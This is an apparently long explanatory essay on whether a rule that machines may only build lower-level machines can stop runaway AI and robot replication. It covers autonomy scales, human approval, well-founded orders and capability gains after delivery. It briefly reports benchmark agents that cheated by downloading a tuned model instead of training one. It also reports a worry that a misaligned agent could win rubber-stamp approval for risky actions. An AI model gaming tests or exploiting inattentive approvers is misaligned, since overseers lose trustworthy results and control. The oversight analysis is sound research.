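On autonomy alone, AlphaGo outranks ChatGPT-3.5, although it can only play Go. A descending rule would let AlphaGo build ChatGPT-3.5 but forbid ChatGPT-3.5 to build AlphaGo. Using all four ratings avoids that result but, like the profiles of capability scores, leaves many pairs unranked. Even if ties are allowed, three of the six pairs have no order, because each system in the pair rates higher than the other on at least one measure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that a system's profile can change considerably when developers give it new tools or deploy it differently, so these ratings apply to a model in a particular setting.

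### How much autonomy people actually give

Evidence from real use supports the idea that autonomy depends on the setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. Researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, but they could see only individual actions in customers' own software.

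By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions switched approval off entirely in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the time from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

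The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. Anthropic points out that this rise was smooth, whereas better models alone should have caused jumps when they were released. The figure then fell somewhat from mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned to work after the holidays.

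Claude also rated the risk and autonomy of 998,481 actions by customers' agents, on scales from 1 to 10. The two ratings often differed. Routine checks that computer systems were working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. An inspector who ranked these uses by autonomy would put the routine checks above moving the chemicals.

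The data are observational and cover only one company's products. Experienced users may choose different tasks, and several models were in use. In the automatic ratings, 73% of actions had a person in the loop, but Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. Some of the risky actions may have been tests or simulations. Still, the approval setting is direct evidence that the same product can run under quite different supervision. Anthropic concludes that autonomy emerges from the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user supervises it, rather than being a fixed property of the model.

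### The case for the scale

Still, autonomy is more closely connected to runaway replication than complexity or general capability is. Suppose a person must approve each copy, which takes a minute. One person working eight hours a day can approve 480 copies daily, so there can be at most 14,400 new machines in thirty days, however capable they are, instead of the billion that unchecked daily copying would produce. Growth is no longer exponential unless the number of people approving copies grows too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the general point that greater autonomy always comes with weaker or less frequent oversight.

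Permissions are also much easier to inspect than description length or generation rank. An inspector can look up which accounts and tools a product has, which actions need approval, and whether software enforces these limits or the product is only instructed to follow them. Feng and colleagues consider reading an agent's code a low-effort first check, though it can't show how the agent and its user will interact.

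However, this argument supports controlling a single permission more than it supports ranking machines. Replication slows because the machine can't build without a person's approval, whether or not it plans its own route through a warehouse. A regulator could let the mobile robot fetch things unsupervised and still require a person's approval before it assembles anything that can build. The self-driving car would also be allowed, since it builds nothing. IDAIS's red line already works this way, since it allows copying with explicit human approval, and a limit on creating sub-agents could do something similar for software.

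### What would have to be locked

A product stays at the level the inspector found only if nobody can change what that level depends on, starting with the approval setting. If users can switch off approvals, as many did in Claude Code, the inspector should use the highest level the product can reach, not the level it has on delivery. The inspector can certify a lower level only if the setting is locked against changes by the user, the product and the builder. For software, the lock must also still work when the software is copied, because an approval check in the program that surrounds a model does nothing if someone copies the model and runs it without that program.

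A machine's level of autonomy also depends on its tools and surroundings. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a certificate can lapse when either changes, and the developer has to apply for renewal. For example, if a warehouse connected the mobile robot to its ordering system, the robot might no longer need a person to supply parts, even though nobody had changed its approval settings.

The approver has to be a person. Feng and colleagues allow an AI to be the user, so the mobile robot could keep its low level while the factory machine approved all its requests. The robot would count as well supervised on their scale, although no human would know what it was building.

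The model itself provides part of the supervision. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped more often than people interrupted it. An update that made the model more confident could reduce these pauses without changing its permissions. A regulator would therefore have to freeze the model or retest it after each update.

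People's attention is the hardest thing to guarantee. SAE International defines roles according to how a car is designed, so a driver who has stopped watching the road is still officially the driver and the car's level doesn't change. Likewise, an agent stays at level 4 even if its approver accepts every request without reading it, and Feng and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent could exploit this to win approval for risky actions. Requiring more approvals might make the problem worse. Anthropic advises against requiring people to approve every action, because this slows the work down without necessarily making it safer, and recommends checking whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Their ability to do so depends on them as much as on the machine, so an inspector can't certify it by examining the product alone.

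## Does building only downward guarantee that a line of machines ends?

A line of machines could go on forever even if a regulator has settled on one of the four scales, every machine obeys the descending rule, and every measurement is exact. Say the first builder scores 100 on a capability test, its product scores 95, and the next two score 92.5 and 91.25, with each machine halving the remaining distance to 90. Every product ranks below its builder, but there is no last machine. The scores never reach 90, so the hundredth machine is practically as capable as the tenth.

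The scale lacks a property called well-foundedness, which means that no sequence in the order can descend forever. Fractions in their usual order lack this property, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on keeps falling without ever reaching zero.

### A floor and a minimum step

A lowest possible score and a minimum drop from builder to product together guarantee that the line ends. If the first builder scores s, no machine can score below m, and every product must score at least d points less than its builder, then at most (s − m)/d machines can follow the first. For example, if the first builder scores 100, the lowest possible score is 0 and the minimum drop is 5, at most 20 machines can follow.

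Neither a floor nor a minimum step is enough alone to guarantee that a line ends. The line that halves its distance to 90 has a floor, but it can continue forever because its steps have no minimum size. With a minimum step but no floor, a line can keep descending through 0, −5, −10 and so on. This could happen with the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose formula sets no lowest value for a model's capability.

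No real test measures endlessly small differences. An inspector who records scores to one decimal place, for example, has in effect chosen a minimum step of 0.1. But with that step, a line that starts at 100 could run to a thousand further machines, so the minimum step still needs to be chosen deliberately.

The margin that protects against measurement error can also serve as the minimum step. With errors of up to one point, and so a margin of more than two, at most 49 machines can follow one that scored 100. This limit holds only if each machine keeps the score it received as a product when it later becomes a builder. If the inspector tests it again, the new score could be up to two points higher, which could cancel nearly the whole drop. The true scores would still fall every time, but perhaps by less and less.

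### Whole-number levels

Whole numbers from zero upwards have a floor and a minimum step built in. A machine at level L can have at most L machines after it in any line, because each is at least one level lower and none can go below zero. Several of the scales already use whole numbers, or could easily do so:

| Scale | First builder | Most machines that can follow it in a line |
|---|---|---|
| Number of screws | 2,000 | 2,000 |
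| Description length | 1 billion bits | 1 billion |
| Five test scores, lower on every skill | 90, 80, 80, 85, 40 | 40 |
| Five test scores, lower on at least one and higher on none | 90, 80, 80, 85, 40 | 375 |
| Feng and colleagues' levels of agent autonomy | Level 5 | 4 |

The test scores are whole numbers and belong to the AI system that trained another one. If every score has to fall each time, the line can continue for at most 40 more systems, because the lowest score is 40. If a single score may fall by one point while the others stay the same, the line can continue for up to 375 more, because the scores add up to 375.

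These are very different guarantees. A line that loses one screw a day could last five and a half years, and one that loses one bit of description a day could last 2.7 million years. The scale with only five levels ends a line quickly, but it also stops machines on the same level from building one another. (A finite generation rank is already a limit of this kind.)

### Levels beyond the whole numbers

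Some well-founded scales set no limit in advance on how long a line can be. Suppose an inspector ranks machines by their level of autonomy and breaks ties by counting parts. A machine at autonomy level 1 with ten parts may then build one at level 0 with a million parts, which may build one with 999,999, and so on.

Every such line ends. Each new machine must have either a lower autonomy level than its builder, or the same level and fewer parts. The level can fall only a finite number of times, and so can the number of parts while the level stays the same. But nobody can tell from the first machine how long the line will be, because that depends on how many parts a builder gives the new machine when the level falls.

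Mathematicians describe such scales with ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω (omega). The sequence continues with ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, and eventually ω², ω³ and beyond. On the inspector's scale, a machine with b parts and autonomy level a is at ω·a + b.

Every level below ω is a whole number, so a machine at level ω has to choose a whole number as its product's level. If it chooses seven, at most seven more machines can follow that product, and if it chooses a trillion, at most a trillion can. A line that starts at ω·2 can make this kind of choice twice, because the first machine can build at ω plus any whole number, and the line can then count down to ω, where the machine chooses again.

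A regulator who knows that every line ends therefore can't say in advance how long a line could get. Capping the number of parts would restore a limit. For example, six autonomy levels and 0 to 1,000 parts allow only 6,006 combinations, so no line could contain more than 6,006 machines.

### Builders that are used up

A line follows one product at each step, but a builder may make many. Building may use up the builder, for instance if the builder takes itself apart for materials. A level 3 machine might then turn itself into a thousand level 2 machines, each of which turns itself into a thousand level 1 machines. After one more such step, there would be a billion machines at level 0.

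Nachum Dershowitz and Zohar Manna worked out the mathematics for this in *Proving Termination with Multiset Orderings* (1979), as a way to prove that computer programs stop. A multiset is a collection in which the same item can occur more than once, such as the levels {3, 1, 1}. One multiset is lower than another if you can get it by replacing one or more of the other's items, each with any finite number of lower items (possibly none). So {2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1} is lower than {3, 1, 1}, although it has twice as many items. Dershowitz and Manna proved that if the order on the items is well-founded, so is the order on the multisets.

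The first machine's family tree must be finite. If the first machine had infinitely many descendants, at least one of its products would too, because it made only finitely many products. The same would be true of one of that machine's products, and so on down. These machines would form a line that never ends, which contradicts the assumption that levels are well-founded.

The argument fails if one machine can make infinitely many products. It also gives no limit on the size of the family unless there is a limit on how many products each machine can make. A level 1 machine that may turn itself into any finite number of level 0 machines behaves like the ordinal ω, because its first step can set the total to any finite number.

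### Hercules and the hydra

A line of machines can run for an extremely long time before it ends, even when the starting level is small and a fixed rule determines the number of products. Kirby and Paris (1982) showed this in *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic* with a game based on the Hydra, the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off.

Their hydra is a finite tree that grows upwards from a root. A head is a topmost point together with the segment that attaches it. The game goes as follows:

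1. At stage n, Hercules cuts off any one head.
2. If the head grew directly from the root, nothing grows back.
3. Otherwise, start at the point where the head was attached and go one segment down towards the root. From there the hydra grows n copies of everything that is left above that segment.

A small hydra might have one neck on the root and some heads on that neck. When Hercules cuts off a head at stage n, the damaged neck remains and n copies of it appear, so a neck with three heads becomes n + 1 necks with two heads each. This is the same as a level 3 machine using itself up to make n + 1 machines of level 2. A neck with no heads left counts as a head on the root, and cutting it off removes it, just as a level 0 machine disappears when its turn comes.

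If Hercules always deals with the lowest-level neck first, the number of stages for the smallest hydras is:

| Heads on the neck | Stages until nothing is left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 22,539,988,369,405 |

The jump comes from the stage number, which sets how many copies grow. In the three-head battle, Hercules finishes the first two-headed neck at stage 37. Cutting the second such neck at stage 38 gives 39 necks with one head each, and clearing each of these roughly doubles the stage number. At one cut a second, the battle would take about 714,000 years.

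Kirby and Paris proved that Hercules wins whatever he does. They assign an ordinal to every hydra, and each cut lowers it, however many heads grow. They also proved that Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for whole numbers, is too weak to prove that every computable strategy wins. It can prove that a particular battle ends, if only by listing all the stages. An inspector restricted to those axioms could therefore certify individual battles but not the game as a whole.

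Even for hydras only two segments high, like the ones in the table, the length of the battle grows faster than any function a program can compute if the number of repetitions of every loop must be set before that loop starts.

The same paper contains an example in plain arithmetic, which Reuben Goodstein had studied in 1944. It starts with 4, written as 2². Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting one gives 3³ − 1 = 26. Writing 26 using powers of 3, changing every 3 to a 4, and subtracting one gives 41, and continuing in the same way gives 60. The numbers keep climbing for an extremely long time, even though the corresponding ordinal falls at every step. They eventually fall to zero, after about 10^121,210,700 steps.

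Any real population of machines would run out of materials before finishing such a process, so the shortage would stop it and the rule of building only downward would play no part.

### Builders that stay

Most builders are not used up by building. A factory that has made one robot can make another, and the multiset argument then no longer applies, because building adds a machine to the collection without removing one. The number of machines may therefore grow without limit even if every line of machines ends.

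A simple model starts with one machine at level L, and no machine wears out. In each period, every machine above level 0 builds one machine exactly one level below itself, beginning in the period after its own construction.

To count the machines after t periods, take one that is three levels below the first. Three building steps led to it, in three different periods. If these were periods 2, 5 and 9, then the first machine made a product in period 2, that product made one in period 5, and the third machine made the one in question in period 9. Since each machine makes only one product per period, the three numbers pick out exactly one machine. There are therefore as many machines three levels down as there are ways to choose three periods out of t. This is the binomial coefficient C(t, 3). The same reasoning works at every level, so

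total after t periods = C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + C(t, 2) + … + C(t, L).

Unrestricted copying would give 2ᵗ machines, the sum of the binomial coefficients from C(t, 0) to C(t, t). The descending rule removes only the terms beyond C(t, L), so it removes nothing until t exceeds L.

| Periods | Starting at level 3 | Starting at level 10 | Unrestricted doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 176 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
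| 20 | 1,351 | 616,666 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 4,526 | 53,009,102 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 40 | 10,701 | 1,221,246,132 | 1,099,511,627,776 |

A level 10 machine that builds only downward has as many descendants after 10 periods as one that obeys no rule. After 20 periods it still has more than half as many. By period 40 the rule has cut the total by 99.9%, from about 1.1 trillion to about 1.22 billion. If the machines built daily, the rule would delay the first billion from day 30 to day 40.

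Starting at level 3 makes a much bigger difference. Growth from level 3 or level 10 is no longer exponential, but it never stops. Over long periods, the number of machines rises roughly as tᴸ, where t is time and L is the starting level, so doubling the time multiplies the number by about eight for level 3 and about a thousand for level 10.

Faster building enlarges a machine's family more when the starting level is higher. If every builder made ten products per period instead of one, each coefficient C(t, j) would be multiplied by 10ʲ. The level 3 machine would then have a family of nearly ten million after 40 periods, instead of 10,701.

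Many of these machines are at level 0 and can't build anything, including about 69% of the machines at period 40 in the level 10 case. A regulator who worries only about builders could leave them out, but they still take up materials, energy or computing power.

The model leaves out wear, which would considerably limit the number of descendants. If every machine stops working after five periods, it can make at most five products. A level 3 machine then has at most 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 descendants. A level 10 machine can still have about 12 million, but no machine appears after period 50. Physical machines do wear out, although people or other machines may repair them. Software doesn't, so someone would have to limit its working life. Limiting the number of products per builder has the same effect, and a population budget restricts the total directly.

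### Agents that can trust only weaker successors

In one branch of AI theory, the descending rule appears without anyone imposing it. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an idealised agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action serves its goal. They asked when such an agent could build a successor that works the same way.

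The builder can't foresee every situation its successor will meet, so it can't check the successor's actions one at a time. It has to prove in general that whatever the successor proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, stresses that this demands much more than accepting one particular judgement.

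Löb's theorem, a result in logic, applies to any consistent proof system T that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. For any statement S, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if it can prove S. So T can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, and an agent that reasons in T can't approve a successor that also reasons in T. According to the reply, the agent has this difficulty even before any change, because it can't confirm that its present reasoning is sound.

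A stronger system can vouch for a weaker one. Call some basic system T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. The agents then form a line:

1. An agent that uses T₃ can prove that T₂ is sound, so it may build an agent that uses T₂.
2. That agent may build one that uses T₁, which may build one that uses T₀.
3. The agent that uses T₀ can't approve a successor with any of these systems, so the line stops.

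An agent's level here is the number of its system, so a line that starts at T₃ contains at most four agents. This limit would suit a regulator who wants lines to end, but it was an obstacle for Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who wanted agents that could keep rebuilding themselves. Each successor can prove less than its builder, so it has to reject any action whose justification needs the assumptions it has lost. Starting at T₁₀₀ allows a longer line, but each successor can still prove less than its builder.

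A machine with a weaker proof system isn't necessarily less capable. The agent that uses T₁ could have better tools and a thousand times its builder's computing power, and be far more effective at any task that doesn't depend on the missing assumptions. The limit also applies only to agents that require proof, and today's AI systems build other systems without proving anything about them.

Even if each agent insists on being able to vouch for the next, the line need not end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions of an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify switching on the next. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the deductive power of these agents never falls below a level set at the start, much like the test scores that fell forever without reaching 90. Whether trust runs out depends on which proof systems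 the agents may use, so requiring each agent to be able to vouch for the next does not by itself give a well-founded order.

Later researchers have tried to avoid the obstacle by changing how the agent reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the logic. Löb's theorem follows from three conditions once an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge:

- If the agent knows A, and knows that A implies B, then it knows B.
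- If it knows A, it knows that it knows A.
- It knows everything that its logic can prove.

Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on logics that satisfy all three. Adding self-referring sentences to the standard versions of these logics makes them inconsistent. The paper offers two replacement logics in which Löb's theorem no longer holds, and argues that they still describe knowledge and belief acceptably.

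Other attempts use probability instead of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Its agents choose whatever has the highest expected value. Demski and colleagues sketch a theorem that an agent which picks its entire plan of action at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its surroundings reward only what it does and not how it thinks. They find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, so no earlier agent is trusting a later one. A second theorem covers agents that decide one step at a time. It assumes that the agent never fails to coordinate with itself in certain ways, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They say such theorems are a long way from being useful as practical advice.

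*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only that a system trust its successor approximately and over a limited period, so the system doesn't have to prove itself sound. A builder that accepts this weaker standard has no logical reason to build downwards.

Builders that rely on tests instead of proof face a different limit. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an automatic gate that compares a program with a proposed replacement and must always reach a decision. They prove that no such gate can approve every real improvement and nothing else. The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the gate decided, so it performs badly if approved and well if rejected. A gate that uses randomness and is right two times in three is also impossible. The same argument works with the comparison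 reversed, so no automatic gate can recognise exactly those programs that rank below their builder.

Guarantees are possible if the gate runs every program for a fixed time, checks a fixed number of proposals, and checks only what happens within those limits. But Moser and colleagues also construct a chain of updates in which the measured score rises at every step while the true score falls. With a descending rule, the opposite risk is that measured levels fall while real ability grows.

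The line ends even if the measured levels don't mean what the inspector thinks they do, as long as they are whole numbers, each is lower than the last, and no machine at level 0 builds anything. For the same reason, a simple generation counter can end a line without measuring anything. But mistakes about what the levels mean remove any assurance that the last machine is weaker than the first.

### Frog cells that build smaller copies

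A laboratory has produced short descending lines from living cells. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) grew stem cells from African clawed frog embryos into balls of about 3,000 cells. The balls develop tiny beating hairs that let them swim, and they live for 10 to 14 days on energy stored in the egg.

The researchers put 12 of these balls in a dish 6 cm across, among roughly 60,000 loose stem cells. As the balls moved, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles, where the cells stuck together. Over five days, a pile of at least 50 cells could grow into a new swimming ball. No offspring formed without parents in the dish. The researchers then moved the offspring into a fresh dish with more loose cells.

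In four of five trials the balls produced one generation of offspring, and in the fifth, which had the densest supply of cells, they produced two. The offspring became smaller and fewer with each generation, until they were too small to develop into swimmers.

If level is measured by size, these clusters follow the descending rule without anyone enforcing it, and the 50-cell minimum is the floor. The lines ended after one or two generations because each step down was large. With the same floor, a line that lost one cell per generation could take 2,950 generations to get from 3,000 cells to 50.

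Kriegman and colleagues then tried to make the lines longer. They used artificial selection, as Brodbeck and colleagues had with their crawlers, but in simulation. Each search started from 16 random body shapes. The program scored a shape by simulating nine organisms of that shape in a dish and counting how many generations of offspring they produced. The researchers ran 49 searches, each taking 48 hours of computing.

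The best shape the researchers could make was a thick C with a narrow mouth that collects loose cells. They shaped frog tissue into this form by hand and put 12 of these organisms in a dish. Three trials produced two, three and four generations. A fungal infection ended the two-generation trial early. The average was 3 generations, compared with 1.2 for the original balls. The number of trials was small, but the difference was statistically significant.

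The C-shaped parents had significantly larger offspring, and lines tended to be longer when the first-generation offspring were larger, with a correlation of 0.93 across the eight trials. Supplying more cells helped less, since tripling their density hardly changed the size of the original balls' offspring.

The C-shaped organisms' offspring were ordinary balls, so the redesign gave the line a higher starting point but didn't prevent the usual decline. Feedback in Kabamba and colleagues' simulated arm removed the decline. A regulator who relied on shrinking offspring to end a line would need to know whether an improvement could remove the decline or only raise the starting point.

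People kept these lines going by supplying new loose cells and clean dishes every round, and from the second round on they picked the 12 largest offspring as parents. The process stops at once if the loose cells are withheld.

Kriegman and colleagues note that this way of reproducing allows offspring to become much larger or much smaller from one generation to the next. In one of their simulated searches, the starting shape built piles that reached only 74% of the size needed to produce offspring, but a later shape descended from it produced two generations.

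## What if a product grows stronger after it leaves its builder?

A level 3 machine can build nothing above level 2. But if it practises, gets better software and reaches level 5 before it builds anything, it can build a level 4 machine, which may improve to level 6 before building its own. Every product is at a lower level than its builder when it leaves, but the levels still rise from one generation to the next, and the line need never end.

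If each product starts d points below its builder and gains g points before it builds, the nth machine after the first will begin building with a score of

s − n(d − g),

where s is the first builder's score. The scores fall only if g is smaller than d. If each machine kept its delivery score for life, the line could still be made to end, but the machines in it might be growing stronger all the while.

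### Delivered and potential capability

Delivered capability is what a product can do when it leaves its builder, as tested then. Potential capability is what it could come to do after training, added tools, more computing time or modification, within a stated cost. If C(x) is the capability of machine x as it stands, and B is the most that anyone may spend on changing it, then

P(x, B) = the highest C(y), over every machine y that someone could turn x into at a cost of at most B.

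Suppose an AI system that scores 70 on a capability test trains a small model that scores 55. Another $1,000 of training would raise the small model's score to 64, and $10,000 instead would raise it to 78. If B is the amount spent on this further training, the small model is 15 points below its builder when B is zero, six points below when B is $1,000, and eight points above when B is $10,000.

It is safer to compare the product's potential with the builder as it stands than to give both machines the same improvement budget, even though the builder could improve too. The humanoid robot with one screw fewer than its builder becomes an exact copy for the cost of a screw, so it doesn't count as lower-level under any budget B that covers one. If the builder had the same budget, it could buy a drop of oil and remain better than the robot, which would then still count as lower-level.

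This comparison is still a strict order. No machine is lower than itself, because its potential is never below its present score. If X's potential is below Y's present score, and Y's potential is below Z's present score, then X's potential is also below Z's present score.

### How large should the cost limit be?

If B is $1,000, the builder can deliver the small model with $1,500 of useful training left undone, and the new owner can pay for it a week later. The owner could also pay in instalments, much as companies could under the EU's one-third threshold, so an inspector has to count everything anyone spends over the product's life. Prepared upgrades are harder to deal with, because the builder could do $10,000 of training in advance and post the result online for anyone to download free, so the cost of a change depends on what other people have already paid for.

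A very large B has the opposite problem. In 1936 Turing described a single machine that can carry out the instructions of any other, and every ordinary computer is such a machine apart from its limits on memory and speed. With enough money, someone could wipe a cheap laptop, connect it to a data centre and install the best AI system in the world. Every general-purpose computer then has the same potential, which is at least as high as the builder's present score. None of them is lower, so the rule forbids the builder to make any of them. (With enough money someone could even bolt a robot to the gripper.)

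An inspector who settles on something in between also has to decide which resources to count. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can turn their abilities into cheap products, sets limits of ten hours, one graphics processor and five million tokens. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Those the model writes count twice as much as those it reads for the first time, and those it has stored from earlier count a tenth as much. Each agent may call only its own model, so that later agents don't score better just because more models are available. A regulator would probably want to allow other models, since the owner of a real product can call any model on the market.

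### Training after delivery

A developer can train a finished model further at little cost. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that developers apply after the initial training. They converted each gain into the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques improved models as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected examples, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

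*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests how much an AI agent can improve a base model, the raw product of the first stage of training, on a small budget. The agent has ten hours on one graphics processor to raise the model's score on a chosen benchmark. In March the best agent reached 23.2% overall, compared with 51.1% for official versions that leading companies had tuned to follow instructions. By November, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), the programming agent Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 32.9% under the same protocol. The score rose because the agents doing the training had improved, while the budget had hardly changed. A product's potential capability can therefore rise while the product itself stays unchanged.

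Some of the agents in *PostTrainBench* cheated, for instance by downloading an official tuned version instead of training their own. Such downloads invalidate a test of training skill, but an inspector should worry about them. If a model that scores 51.1% is free to download, an inspector who trains for ten hours and reports 23.2% has underestimated the product by more than half.

### From random moves to superhuman play

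The most extreme gain was made by AlphaZero, a program that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in December 2017. It learned board games by playing against itself. It knew the rules of chess but at first chose moves at random, so an inspector who tested it then would have ranked it below a child who had just learned to play. After about four hours of training, it played better than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, which could already beat any human player.

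DeepMind used some 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games over those four hours, or about 20,000 chip-hours. Setting B in hours would have left out most of this computation. The gain also depended on each game ending with a clear winner and loser, and many jobs have no such outcome.

Later systems needed less to start with. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero without being given the rules. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model by similar trial and error, without first showing the model any worked solutions. The model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American schools, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

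Robots can learn this way in simulation, and the training time required has fallen quickly. *nanoG1* is a walking controller for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. Its developer trained it from scratch, with no recordings of people or robots walking. The first version to walk fully took 6.1 hours to train. Six days later, the developer had cut this to 58.9 seconds on a single graphics processor, mostly through a faster simulator and a better training method. These are one developer's figures for one skill, but an inspector who had set B at an hour of computing would no longer have been right about this robot after those six days.

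### Settings that cost nothing

A model can also improve without further training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) concerns a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, the program that connects a model to the test. This harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record in long games. OpenAI then switched on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another that summarises a long history instead of cutting it. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

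OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found the same pattern. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Because the gain saved money, it would count under any choice of B, however small.

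ARC Prize still reports the standard score because giving every company the same minimal interface makes comparisons fairer. An inspector applying the descending rule is instead concerned with what the product can do when its owner sets it up well.

### More computing time per task

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has repeated its evaluations with much larger computing budgets. Its *More compute, more capability* measures hacking ability with the 80% time horizon that METR uses for software tasks. For leading models, the estimate was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. A builder with a five-hour horizon would rank above such a product at the smaller budget and well below it at the larger one.

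*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Models could use up to a thousand times the usual number of tokens, summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and submit answers repeatedly. At large budgets, newer models usually scored higher, solving harder problems more reliably. AISI found that they also gained more from the extra computing than older models did. This complicates the descending rule, because a product is often newer than its builder.

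In some of the tests, including all of those on hacking, the models received feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded. This is realistic for hacking, since a hacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, but a doctor may not find out for months whether a diagnosis was right. On medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual computing budget, so more computing did little to help.

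*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found much smaller gains from larger token budgets, even in hacking. On a set of tasks called Cybench, one model's success rate barely changed when the evaluators simulated different limits, even though it had run out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed. On another set, nearly all the successes came within 2.5 million tokens, and doubling the limit added almost nothing. These results may be compatible with AISI's, since about 8% of AISI's own hacking tasks were solved only at ten million tokens or more. An inspector can't assume that a model which runs out of tokens would have succeeded with more, or that a score which has levelled off will stay level at ten times the budget.

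Extra computing on each task can also make up for less training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that each factor of ten saved in training requires roughly 1.4 factors of ten more computing per task. A product trained with a tenth of its builder's computing power might therefore match it by using about 25 times as much on each task. This substitution has limits, because models with more training still reach higher scores at any given budget. The owner also pays the extra cost on every task but would pay for further training only once, so B should include running costs over some stated period.

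### New software in the same body

A robot's owner can replace its control software without changing its body. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested how much difference this makes by having general language models control a simulated Unitree G1. Each model had five practice episodes on each of ten household and industrial tasks, and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted every task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting.

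*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports results for nine models that wrote programs to direct a humanoid robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. Their average scores, which include credit for partly finished tasks, ranged from 29.1 for Claude Fable 5.1 to 71.0 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which completed 61 of its 100 episodes. All nine earned full marks for walking through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack.

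All nine models controlled the same body, so the body has no capability score of its own. If a factory machine scored 50 on these tasks, it could deliver the humanoid with the weakest model and stay within the rule. The buyer could then connect the strongest model, and the robot would score 21 points higher than its builder. The scores come from ten simulated tasks, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a real warehouse.

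The connection between software and body also matters. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which an OpenAI model used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, the model succeeded in five of ten attempts. After Robocurve added tools that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, the model succeeded in all ten, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. The sample is small, but the model and the arms were the same throughout.

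*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar across several robots at Anthropic. One model's success at handling kitchen objects rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a simple cursor over the camera image to find out what was there and how far away it was. Depth maps and outlines of the objects made almost no difference. Language models that supervised a specialised robot controller did worse on familiar tasks than the controller did alone, because they sometimes overrode good decisions. An inspector therefore can't estimate a product's potential by adding up the gains from every available tool.

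People can be controllers too. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in October 2024, apparently with human operators controlling them remotely, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). The bodies were good enough to tend a bar even though Tesla's software wasn't. An inspector could likewise have a skilled operator control a robot to find out what its body might do with better software.

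### Learning from experience

Berman and colleagues also gave models repeated attempts at simple control problems, such as balancing a pendulum and keeping a ball in the air with pinball flippers. On the first try, the older models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did very slightly better on average than most of the later ones, but Opus 4.5 and 4.6 improved much more with practice. An inspector would therefore have ranked the newer models slightly lower after one attempt but higher after repeated attempts.

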